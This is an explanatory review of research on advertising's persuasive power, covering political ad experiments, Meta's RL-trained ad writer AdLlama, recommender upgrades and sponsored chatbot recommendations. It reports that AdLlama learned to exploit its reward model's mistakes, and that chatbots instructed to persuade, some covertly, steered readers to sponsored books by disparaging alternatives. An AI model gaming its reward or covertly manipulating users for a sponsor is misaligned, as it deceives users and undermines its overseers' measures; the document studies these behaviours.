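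Political campaigns also run their own experiments of this kind. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the complete archive of Swayable, a company that tests ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. The archive covers 146 experiments with 617 ads and over 500,000 participants. The average ad raised support by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 races for Congress and other offices below the presidency, by 1.2 points in the same types of races in 2020, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

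Some ads persuaded more than others. After removing noise, Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was roughly half the average effect. In the presidential race it was 0.3 points, so an ad two standard deviations above the average would have raised support by 1.4 points, compared with 0.8 for an average ad. Campaigns would have had trouble identifying such an ad without an experiment. The researchers coded each ad for features such as tone, emotion, speaker and use of facts, but these predicted very little about how well an ad worked. Features that seemed to help in 2018 often didn't in 2020.

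These figures overstate the effect of advertising in practice, because participants had agreed to watch the ads and answered questions immediately afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in a real campaign, where people look away, skip the ad or forget it before election day.

In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested an organisation's eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The ads were aimed at 2 million persuadable voters in five swing states and cost more than $4 per person, about thirty times the per-person cost of the typical Yahoo campaign. The researchers randomly withheld the ads from some of these voters and then checked who had voted. On average, the ads had no detectable effect on turnout.

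The ads may have changed who turned out. Turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups is barely statistically significant (t = 2.09, according to *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, 2025). Estimates this close to the threshold tend to be too large, so the true difference may well be smaller. The experiment can't show how many people switched candidates.

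Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The study included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates, donations, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate.

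Most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and the researchers found no effect among Democrats or Republicans taken separately, so the lack of an overall effect probably isn't mainly due to the two sides' ads cancelling out. It may be mainly due to the targeting. Supporters already like their candidate, and the most common kind of ad asked for money instead of trying to change anyone's mind. The study is therefore better evidence of how parties used these platforms in 2020 than of the most they could achieve with them.

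### Whether ads have become more effective

Estimates of the effect of television advertising have shrunk over the years, whereas one would expect them to have grown if better targeting and delivery had made ads much more powerful. In the 1980s, researchers ran experiments that showed different ads to different households on the same cable system. Shapiro and colleagues cite a review of these experiments by Lodish and colleagues (1995), which found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products. Their own average for 2010 to 2014 is 0.023. Average long-run elasticities are much higher, above 0.15, in three meta-analyses of published estimates, including one by Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011). Doubling a brand's advertising would raise sales by at least 11% according to the meta-analyses, 3.5% according to the 1980s experiments and 1.6% according to the newer data.

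Online and political ads show no clear rise in effect either, though the comparisons cover only a few years. The median lift in conversions was 8% on Google in 2015, and the median lift in final steps was 5% on Facebook in 2019 and 2020. In presidential races, the average ad moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points in 2016 and 0.8 in 2020.

The technology may still have made a difference, because part of the decline in television estimates is probably due to better measurement. When Shapiro and colleagues analysed their own data without adjusting for store, season or trends, the median elasticity was 0.030 instead of 0.014. Switching from crude methods to careful ones could therefore halve a field's estimates even if the ads worked as well as before. Researchers and journals also prefer to publish large, significant effects, which inflates meta-analyses. The comparison with the 1980s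 experiments is fairer, because researchers had randomised the ads and the results were almost certainly not selected for being impressive. But each of those tests had at most about 3,000 households, so their average is uncertain too.

Competition can also hide an improvement. Suppose every brewer adopts a targeting system that makes its ads twice as good at reaching beer drinkers. The people who see one brewer's ads will also see more better-targeted ads from its competitors, so the measured effect of any one campaign may hardly change. A brewer that kept the old system would probably have lost customers, and that loss would have shown the new system's value.

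Better advertising technology could also lead to saturation and lower the average effect of the ads people see. A company that finds advertising profitable will usually buy more of it until the next ad is barely worth its price. Cheaper or better-aimed ads encourage companies to run campaigns whose effects would once have been too small to be worth paying for. Audiences have changed too, and someone watching television with a phone in hand may take in less of an ad than a viewer did in 1985.

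The Swayable archive shows how much an ad's effect depends on circumstances. The average effect in races below the presidency fell from 2.3 points to 1.2 in two years, on the same testing platform. Campaigns are unlikely to have become half as good at making ads in that time. The candidates were different, and in 2020 a presidential election was competing for voters' attention. A change in technology would need a very large effect to be distinguishable from changes like these.

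The historical record is weak evidence about whether better technology brings more influence. It does count against the idea that decades of progress in advertising have made a typical ad five or ten times as effective, since a gain that large would probably have shown up despite these complications. A gain of 20% or 50% could easily have gone unnoticed without a randomised comparison of the old and new systems.

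### How much a small effect matters

These results could be evidence of a limit on influence. Professionals made the ads, often with large budgets, yet the average effects were small for nearly every audience studied. In the Swayable archive, even an ad two standard deviations above average was only about 3 percentage points more persuasive than the average ad in the 2018 races, and at most one point more persuasive in 2020. If people mostly ignore ads, or have already made up their minds about Coca-Cola and Donald Trump, a better persuader may not have much more effect.

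The other reading is that small effects are often large enough to matter. In a 2020 Yale news release, *Political ads have little persuasive power*, Coppock said that effects of the size his team found could decide a close election. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 12,000 votes out of five million, so the result would have changed if roughly one voter in 850, or 0.12%, had switched from him to Trump. An effect of 0.12 percentage points is far smaller than any of these survey experiments could detect. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest that choosing an above-average ad over a below-average one could decide a close race, and that a campaign should spend over 10% of its media budget on finding out which ads work.

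In a Cato Institute research brief on the Facebook and Instagram study, the researchers calculate that an extra $1,000 of party advertising produced at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who changed sides, and at most $2,208 in donations. The true values could be zero. Earlier research put television at about 6 votes per $1,000. The results therefore don't rule out that the Facebook and Instagram ads, despite having no detectable effect on voters, won more votes per dollar than television, or even that they raised enough in donations to cover their cost.

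Both readings can be true. An ad's average effect on a person is small, but its consequences also depend on how many people it reaches, what it costs and how close the contest is. A small advantage in advertising is worth having in a close race, but it gives a campaign little control over the outcome. If 6,000 voters can decide a race, so can the opponent's ads, a news story or rain on election day, and campaigns can't tell in advance which races will be that close.

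The absolute effect of a proportionate gain depends on the size of the starting effect. Suppose a better model made every ad 50% more persuasive. The average presidential ad in the Swayable archive would persuade 1.2% of viewers instead of 0.8%, even among people who had agreed to watch. The median Facebook campaign would produce three extra conversions per 10,000 people instead of two. The advertiser's profits could rise by more than half, but the people who saw the ads would behave almost exactly as before.

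### Ads and conversations

Evidence on ads can't establish an upper limit on how persuasive a conversation with a chatbot can be. An ad is usually short and can't respond to the viewer, who may not be paying attention. In a conversation, people say what they think and why, and the chatbot can answer their particular objections, give more evidence or try another argument.

The single open conversation about universal basic income that Velez and colleagues tested moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, ten times as much as the average presidential ad in Coppock and colleagues' experiments. Participants had agreed to take part in both cases, so the contrast between the laboratory and ordinary life doesn't fully explain the difference. Some of it must come from the subject, because most Americans had firm views about Clinton and Trump by 2016 and probably thought much less about universal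 basic income.

Some of the chatbot's effect may also come from the amount of argument rather than the conversation. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, a video of a human teacher was about as persuasive as the chatbot, although the teacher couldn't respond to viewers. A long, well-made case on an unfamiliar policy may persuade people about equally well as a video or a conversation. Campaigns have rarely been able to use such a case at scale because few voters will sit through it.

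## What better models add to ad writing and targeting

A company can test whether a better model makes ads more effective by keeping the products and the audience the same and changing only the model that writes the ads or chooses who sees them. Meta ran one of the largest tests of this kind in early 2024, when it randomly gave almost 35,000 Facebook advertisers one of two ad-writing models. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), who all work or used to work at Meta, report in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* that the better model raised the click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) by 6.7%.

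### Training a model on clicks

Meta's tool suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of an ad. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

Both models in the test were the same size and started from the same Meta language model, Llama 2 Chat. The comparison model was trained to imitate ads, some rewritten by a larger model and others by human contractors. The other model, AdLlama, had extra training based on how people responded to past ads.

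For this training, Jiang and colleagues first collected about 7 million pairs of ads from advertisers who had tried several texts with the same image and the same targeting. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the better one. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to give each text a score that predicts which one wins:

Probability that text 1 beats text 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score 2 − score 1))

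Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher has a 73% chance. Finally, AdLlama wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted AdLlama to write high-scoring ads more often.

The reward model picked the winner in new pairs only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is partly because the click data are noisy. Some texts had as few as 2,000 views, or about 60 clicks, and two equally good texts with that many views would typically differ by about 9 clicks by chance. A weak predictor can still be useful if the company tests its suggestions on real users. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) argues that, with such testing, getting a strong ad into the set of candidates matters more than ranking it first.

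AdLlama also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Past a certain point in training, its scores kept rising but its ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues used human ratings and a separate reward model to choose an earlier version.

In the ten-week test, advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% interval for the relative gain runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so it is fairly clear that the rate rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Without adjustment for differences between advertisers, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative gain of 13%.

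Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, though no more ads. The extra variations could explain part of the gain, because they gave the delivery system more versions to choose from.

Since the two models were the same size, the test measures the value of training a model for a particular goal, not how much a larger or more generally capable model would add. It can't show whether AI writes better ads than people do, because both groups of advertisers had an AI tool.

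### From clicks to sales

At a click-through rate of 3.1%, a million views produce 31,000 clicks. A 6.7% relative gain adds about 2,080, or one extra click for every 480 views. The confidence interval runs from about 200 to 4,100 extra clicks. If the click-through rate were 0.5%, the same gain would add only 335 clicks.

Suppose 2% of the people who click buy something. The original 31,000 clicks would lead to 620 purchases, and the extra 2,080 would lead to about 42 more if those visitors were just as likely to buy. If purchases rose by only half the percentage that clicks did, as in the Google experiments that Johnson and colleagues pooled, there would be about 21 extra purchases instead.

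Jiang and colleagues trained their model on clicks because purchases were too rare and the purchase data too noisy. Clicks are an even weaker measure of beliefs than of sales. People click out of curiosity or disagreement, and an ad can change the mind of someone who scrolls past it.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured sales directly in experiments at a large online retailer. In one, AI rewrote the titles of Google ads for about half of 1.2 million products. In another, 13.7 million customers received marketing messages on their phones. The control group got one of roughly 2,000 messages written by staff, while about 40% of the treatment group got one of nearly 2.7 million AI-written variants.

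Fang and colleagues describe the effect on sales in advertising as undetectable, but they also count four of the five applications they analysed in detail as having positive effects, which must include at least one of the two advertising experiments. Either way, both experiments could have missed a worthwhile gain, and would probably have missed one of 6.7%. Judging by the averages and standard deviations they report, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sales of about 11% in the first experiment and 8% in the second. Only 40% of the treatment group in the second experiment got AI-written messages, so those messages would have had to raise sales by about 19% to produce that 8% rise.

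The retailer's sales rose most where AI provided a service that didn't exist before. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with a control group that got only an automatic notice that no help was available. Sales rose by 2% to 3% where AI improved an existing search system or added to existing product descriptions. Replacing a good ad-writing model with a better one is probably more like these improvements to existing systems.

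Experiments that compare AI with human writers have mixed results. Participants in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) preferred AI-written ads 59.1% of the time when the ads used general principles of persuasion, but only 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie, when the ads were written for a particular personality. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) measured clicks rather than preferences. They asked people to create ads with either a human or an AI partner, then ran the ads on the social network X. The two kinds of ad had almost the same click-through rate over 4.9 million views, but with only 7,546 clicks, a difference of less than about 6% would be hard to detect.

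### Better wording or a different audience

A higher click-through rate may not mean that an ad is better written, because a platform can show two ads in the same test to different kinds of people. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) gives the example of a landscaper who tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The platform randomly assigns each user to one of the two ads, but its algorithm then decides which of those users actually see it. The first ad may go mostly to people interested in crafts and decoration, and the second to people who care about the environment. If the second ad gets more clicks, that may be because environmentalists like this landscaper more, whichever ad they see.

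A small difference in audience can produce a gain as large as AdLlama's. Suppose keen gardeners click on either ad 5% of the time and everyone else clicks 1% of the time. If keen gardeners make up half the first ad's audience and 55% of the second's, the click-through rates are 3% and 3.2%. The second ad's rate is 6.7% higher, even though the wording made no difference. The first ad could have a 3% higher click-through rate than the second within each group and still have a lower rate overall.

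Braun and Schwartz found divergent delivery in their test of recruitment ads for the City of Detroit, which reached 96,150 people on Facebook and Instagram. Women were 52.2% of those who saw the ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers, which featured a man. The researchers could detect this difference only because the platform reports gender, unlike most of the other information it uses to choose an audience.

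Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, had access to much more of this information for *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. For 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, they compared the two ads' audiences on 86 characteristics, including the numerical profile Meta uses to rank ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Many advertisers had deliberately given the two ads different budgets or target audiences. Among tests with matching settings, the audiences still differed by that much in 14.4% of comparisons for campaigns aimed at conversions and 5.1% for campaigns aimed at awareness.

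Meta's lift tests, which withhold an ad from a control group much as ghost-ad experiments do, had almost no imbalance. But Braun and Schwartz point out that running a lift test for each of two ads doesn't solve the problem, because the two audiences may still differ.

Braun and Schwartz think advertisers can't isolate the effect of wording with the platforms' A/B tests. Burtch and colleagues are more optimistic, and advise advertisers to keep every setting identical, choose where the ads appear by hand, and ask the platform to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking clicks or sales. They found only three recent tests that met their strictest conditions, plus 17 older ones. These had little or no imbalance, but Burtch and colleagues don't guarantee that the method always works.

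Meta's test of AdLlama assigned advertisers at random, which made the advertisers comparable but not necessarily the people who saw their ads. Some of the 6.7% gain may therefore come from AdLlama's texts helping the delivery system find people who click more. The training data could have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference within each pair of past ads to the text, but the platform may have shown the two texts to different people. This distinction may not matter to an advertiser who only wants more clicks, but it matters a great deal when judging whether better models write more persuasive text.

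### Choosing whom to persuade

Better targeting alone can increase an ad's influence, but only if the algorithm finds people whose behaviour the ad will change, rather than people who would have bought the product anyway.

Meta uses data from other websites and apps, such as records of purchases, to decide who sees an ad. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) reports a large randomised experiment in which the median cost of winning one extra customer was $43.88 with these data and $60.19 without them. At those costs, the same budget won about 37% more customers with the data, though the customers won were still a small share of the people who saw the ads.

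Political campaigns can also use models to match messages to voters. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They measured how different people responded to a set of policy ads, then used machine learning to choose an ad for each new participant. They ran survey experiments and assigned the ads themselves, so divergent delivery was not a problem.

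When all the ads were about the same policy, microtargeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternative strategies tested. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and the researchers found no further benefit from using more than one personal characteristic. If targeting by one characteristic provides most of the benefit, a more sophisticated model with more personal data may add little.

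The best-known study supporting personality targeting reported larger effects on behaviour. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues described three field experiments that reached over 3.5 million people. They used Facebook likes to find audiences who were, for example, extraverted or introverted, and showed them ads written for one type or the other. Ads that matched the audience's personality produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ads.

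Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in a 2018 letter that the design did not rule out divergent delivery. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) explains that platforms learn from early responses to a campaign and can then send each version to different users. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. A benefit from matching can't be due to one ad being better with everyone, but the algorithm could still have found different people for each ad within both the extraverted and the introverted audience. The experiments therefore show that the matched campaigns performed better, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from psychological persuasion.

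### Sponsored recommendations in chatbots

A chatbot can choose a product for someone and also argue for it. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue. They randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

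| How participants found a book | Share who chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Telling the chatbots to persuade made far more difference than switching from search to chat. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and either added warnings about the other books or described them briefly and without enthusiasm. These two tactics for playing down the alternatives were the strongest predictors of whether a conversation ended with the person choosing a sponsored book.

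Participants had little reason to resist being steered. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, over 60% in every group took the dollar, though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between groups. So the chatbots changed which book people chose, but there was no sign that they made people want a book more. Steering someone towards a particular laptop or pension would probably be harder.

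Salvi and colleagues used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them. But each group had only about 80 people per model, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 21 percentage points or more. All five models were also from roughly the same generation, so the results provide little evidence on whether sponsored recommendations become more effective as models improve.

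Some evidence comes from ordinary use, though none of it is randomised. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's chatbot conversations to their web browsing. After a chatbot recommended a brand that a person had shown no recent interest in, the chance that they searched for it within a week was 7.2%, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks. Visits to pages selling the brand at online retailers rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Other brands in the same category that the chatbot didn't mention gained much less, so a general interest in shopping doesn't explain the result. The person may still have become interested in the brand during the conversation for some other reason. Iannelli and Ai had no data on purchases, and they work for a company that measures how brands appear in AI answers.

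Surveys suggest that chatbot advice both prompts and prevents many purchases. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a July 2026 survey in which about 57.5% of American adults who used AI said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it, and the same percentage said they had decided against a purchase because of a chatbot's advice.

Southern (2026), in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S*, reports that most advertisers have so far seen no sales from paid ads in ChatGPT, and that visits from these ads earned a fraction of what visits from paid search ads did. This doesn't show that ChatGPT ads are less persuasive, because many people who click on a search ad were already about to buy.

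## What each new generation of recommender adds to clicks, sales and time spent

For two decades, companies have been replacing the recommenders that choose ads and posts, testing each new version on live users. These tests come closer than most evidence to directly comparing a better model with a worse one. When Meta's executives credit a single new ad model with a gain, it is often a 1% to 3% increase in conversions. They have also reported gains above 15%, usually from several changes at once.

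### From ratings to sequences

Early recommenders predicted ratings. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. One of the most successful methods in the contest was matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky explain in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). The ratings form a huge table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, and almost every cell is empty. To fill in the gaps, the method gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers, and multiplies the two lists together:

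Predicted rating = usual rating for this customer and film + (*c*₁ × *f*₁ + *c*₂ × *f*₂ + …)

Here the *c*s are the customer's numbers and the *f*s are the film's. Training starts from random values and adjusts them until the predictions come close to customers' actual ratings. The first number might end up measuring how serious a film is, and the second how violent, though nobody chooses these meanings. If a customer has 0.8 and -0.5, and a film has 1.0 and 0.4, the match adds 0.8 × 1.0 - 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6 stars, to the predicted rating.

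In the 2010s, companies moved to deep neural networks that predict actions, such as clicking, watching to the end or buying. These networks can use hundreds of facts, including the time of day and the person's device. They are too slow to score everything on a platform, so companies narrow the options in stages. In the ad system that Meta (2024) describes, a retrieval stage first cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, and larger models then rank those. Retrieval handles about a thousand times as many ads as the later stages and has very little time, so it has to use simpler models, which may drop the best ad before the larger models can rank it.

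A recommender's effect also depends on what it predicts. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system that ranked videos by expected watch time, because ranking by clicks favoured misleadingly titled videos that people soon stopped watching.

Deep ranking models mostly reduce a person's past activity to summaries, such as how many cooking videos they watched last week. The newest recommenders keep the whole sequence of actions and learn to predict the next one, as a language model predicts the next word. Someone who watches three videos about tents and then checks a mountain weather forecast is probably about to go camping, which a count of topics might not show.

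*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta's version, HSTU. A large platform has billions of posts and gets new ones every second, while a language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 pieces of words. The researchers therefore redesigned the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and made it 5 to 15 times faster on long histories. Their largest recommender had 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. Most of a recommender's parameters usually store a list of numbers for each user or item, so its size isn't comparable to a language model's.

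Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, replaced the separate stages of its recommender with one model. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains that each video gets a short code, and similar videos have similar codes. The model uses a person's history to generate the codes of the videos to show next.

Meta has begun to use related methods. According to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of Meta's October 2026 investor call, a system that generates candidates in this way now supplies half the traffic for Reels (short videos) on Facebook. The system can pick out a promising new post before many people have reacted to it. On Instagram, Meta now scores several Reels together as a sequence. Two videos of the same goal may each be a good choice on its own, but few people want to watch both.

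### How much more compute adds

Zhai and colleagues found that most older deep ranking models stopped improving when given more compute, while the quality of their new models kept rising across a thousandfold increase. The improvement followed a power law:

Prediction error = *a* × compute^(-*b*)

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. If each tenfold increase cut the error by 5%, a thousandfold increase would cut it by about 14%. So returns to compute diminish, as they do for persuasion. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, described "healthy scaling laws" for a newer recommendation model in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), but she did not give the curve.

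A company needs a live test to find out how much more people will click or watch, because a scaling curve for prediction error doesn't show this. Zhai and colleagues tested their model against Meta's existing system on live users, and it raised the main measure of engagement by 12.4% and the main measure of consumption by 4.4%. They don't say which user actions either measure counts.

In the OneRec report, the new model used ten times as much computation as the old one, and in live use people spent 0.54% more time in Kuaishou's main app and 1.24% more in its lighter version. Dividing these percentage gains by the percentage increase in compute, as earlier, gives 0.0006 and 0.0014, compared with 0.018 for language models in political conversations. Some of the gain presumably came from the new design, so compute alone may have added less.

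Andromeda, Meta's retrieval system for ads, had a far larger increase in size. Swipe Insight's *Meta Introduces Andromeda* lists a 10,000-fold increase in model capacity alongside a 6% improvement in recall (the share of relevant ads that retrieval finds) and an 8% improvement in "ads quality" on selected segments. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases, so the 8% gain averages about 2% for each. This is only a rough estimate, because ads quality is Meta's own measure and capacity is not the same as compute.

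Time spent in an app can't keep rising in proportion to improvements in its recommender. For someone who already spends two hours a day there, a tenfold increase would take 20 hours. A more useful measure is how much time each tenfold improvement in the recommender adds, and whether the next one adds as much. Two or three systems, measured in different ways, are not enough to determine this.

More compute also doesn't always mean higher costs. OneRec did ten times as much computation as the old multi-stage system but cost about a tenth as much to run, because it used its chips much more efficiently. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a redesign that cut total computation by 94% and, in live use, increased time spent in the two apps by 0.47% and 0.74%. A company that gets 1% more viewing at a lower cost has made an excellent investment, even though the gain is tiny compared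 with the increase in compute.

Meta rarely gives investors enough information for this sort of calculation. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Li said that a new ad-ranking model used more compute and data than earlier ones, but did not say how much more. Meta's total capital expenditure can't be used instead, because it also pays for chatbots, personal agents and the training of large language models. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that this expenditure rose from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.9 billion a year later.

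### Why better predictions on old data may mean little

Most academic research on recommenders uses offline tests, which need no live users. Researchers hide the last film or product in each person's history, have the model rank thousands of candidates, and check how often the hidden one ranks near the top. The test is cheap and anyone can repeat it. However, people could choose only from what the old recommender showed them, so if a new model suggests a film that someone would have loved but never came across, the test counts it as a mistake.

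Live results can differ from offline ones, so Covington and colleagues used offline measures to guide development at YouTube but relied on live tests for the final decision. In the Netflix Prize, the winning team reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from about 0.95 stars to 0.86, but Netflix never put the full winning system into use. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), who worked at Netflix, explain in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 stars* that the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering effort. By then Netflix had also moved from posting DVDs to streaming, where it could observe what people watched instead of relying on their ratings.

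Even the offline gains may not be real. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, including decades-old versions of "people who liked this also liked that", often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat those methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

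The main reason is that researchers tend to tune their own model carefully and compare it with an untuned baseline. Every paper can then report progress over the last one while the field hardly advances. In a larger follow-up in 2021, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, the same group and a colleague found that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural systems they reproduced.

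Later replications have found the same problem in newer methods. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) retested a well-known method that replaced the multiplication step in matrix factorisation with a neural network. They found that the original multiplication worked substantially better once they tuned it properly. In *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss*, Klenitskiy and Vasilev (2023) examined the claim that the sequence model BERT4Rec was better than an older one, SASRec. When they trained both with the same objective, SASRec performed better.

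Companies' recommenders may still have improved despite these findings. In a live test the baseline is usually the system already in use, which a large team has spent years tuning, so a weak baseline is much less of a worry. Companies also have far more data than the public datasets, which large neural networks tend to need. But outsiders can't rerun Meta's tests to look for mistakes, as they can with academic tests.

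### What Meta has told investors

The table's figures for the second quarter of 2025 come from AdExchanger's *Meta Crushed Q2 Ad Revenue*, and those for the third quarter of 2026 come from Eastmoney and Hutchinson's *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (2026). The figures for the other two quarters come from Meta's prepared remarks. GEM is Meta's large ad-ranking model, and Lattice is a design that lets one model replace several specialised ones.

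| Quarter | What changed | Where | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Andromeda personalisation | Ads on Instagram and Facebook | About 5% and 3% more conversions | Not stated |
| Q3 2025 | New ad-ranking model | Instagram | Over 2% more conversions | Earlier models, in a pilot |
| Q3 2025 | Lattice | Ads for apps | Nearly 3% more conversions | Not stated |
| Q3 2025 | Andromeda models merged | Facebook | 14% higher "ads quality" | Not stated |
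| Q3 2025 | Better recommendations | Facebook and Threads | 5% and 10% more time spent | Not stated |
| Q2 2026 | Largest single Reels ranking release | Instagram | 0.15% more sessions | Not stated |
| Q2 2026 | Language models to infer ad preferences | Instagram | 1% more conversions in apps | Not stated, early pilots |
| Q2 2026 | GEM and models of user interests | Facebook ads | 8.3% more clicks, 15.7% more conversions | Not stated |
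| Q3 2026 | Several relevance launches | Instagram Reels | Over 4% more time spent | Not stated |
| Q3 2026 | Generated candidates | Facebook Reels | 1% more watch time | Not stated |

The reported gains for the second quarter of 2026 range from 0.15% to 15.7%, but they measure very different things. The 0.15% is a gain in Instagram sessions, or visits to the app. It is small partly because most people open Instagram out of habit, however good the Reels recommendations are, and partly because sessions are counted across the whole app. Even so, if each of Instagram's 2 billion daily users opened it ten times a day, 0.15% would be 30 million extra sessions a day.

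The 15.7% figure combines several changes. In July, Li credited GEM and improved models of users' interests. When Meta repeated the figure in October, it listed Andromeda and a system that predicts interest in brand-new ads among the main improvements (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*). These descriptions are not enough to determine how much any one model contributed, or whether the comparison was with the previous quarter's system or an older one.

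Conversions rose more than clicks, so conversions per click rose by about 7%. GEM may have become better at finding people who will buy after they click, whether or not the ads changed their minds.

### How small gains compound

Gains of 1% to 3% add up if a company keeps making them. Each release multiplies what the earlier ones achieved, so after *n* releases that each add a gain of *g*, the total is:

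Total gain = (1 + *g*)ⁿ - 1

A company that launches one successful model each quarter has 20 in five years.

| Gain per release | Simple sum after 20 releases | Compounded | Releases needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 22% | 70 |
| 2% | 40% | 49% | 35 |
| 3% | 60% | 81% | 24 |

Many teams often work on a large recommender and launch improvements at the same time, so 35 releases could take much less than nine years. Recommenders may have had most of their effect on people's habits through an accumulation of small gains. A user would hardly notice a 2% change, and few experiments outside the company could detect one, but a long series of them could double the time spent or the ads clicked.

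The true total is probably smaller than this, because companies launch the versions that scored well, and chance inflates their scores. If a quarter of each measured 2% gain were luck, the true total gain after 20 releases would be 35% instead of 49%.

Improvements also overlap. Suppose two teams find different ways to recognise the same people who are about to buy a car. Each method might add 2% when tested against the old system, but the two together might add only 2.5%, so adding up the separate results would overstate the gain. Testing the second method with the first already in place avoids this error, because the test then measures only what the second method adds.

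The overall gain on a platform is the average of the gains on its parts, weighted by each part's share of the total. If Instagram and Facebook each produced half of all conversions, their 2025 gains of 5% and 3% would make an overall gain of 4%, not 8%. Likewise, if Reels took up half of the time people spend on Instagram, 4% more time on Reels would be 2% more time on Instagram. The increase would be smaller if some of the extra time on Reels replaced time spent looking at friends' photos.

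Year-on-year growth combines the effect of better recommenders with that of other changes, so it can't show how much the recommenders added in total. Meta reported that time spent on Instagram rose by a double-digit percentage in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and attributed most of this to better recommendations. But creators also made new content, Meta changed the product, and the World Cup began in June. Revenue growth has the same problem. Meta's ad revenue grew by 27% over the same year, because the company showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more for each. Meta attributed the higher price to better ad performance, but also to the economy and exchange rates.

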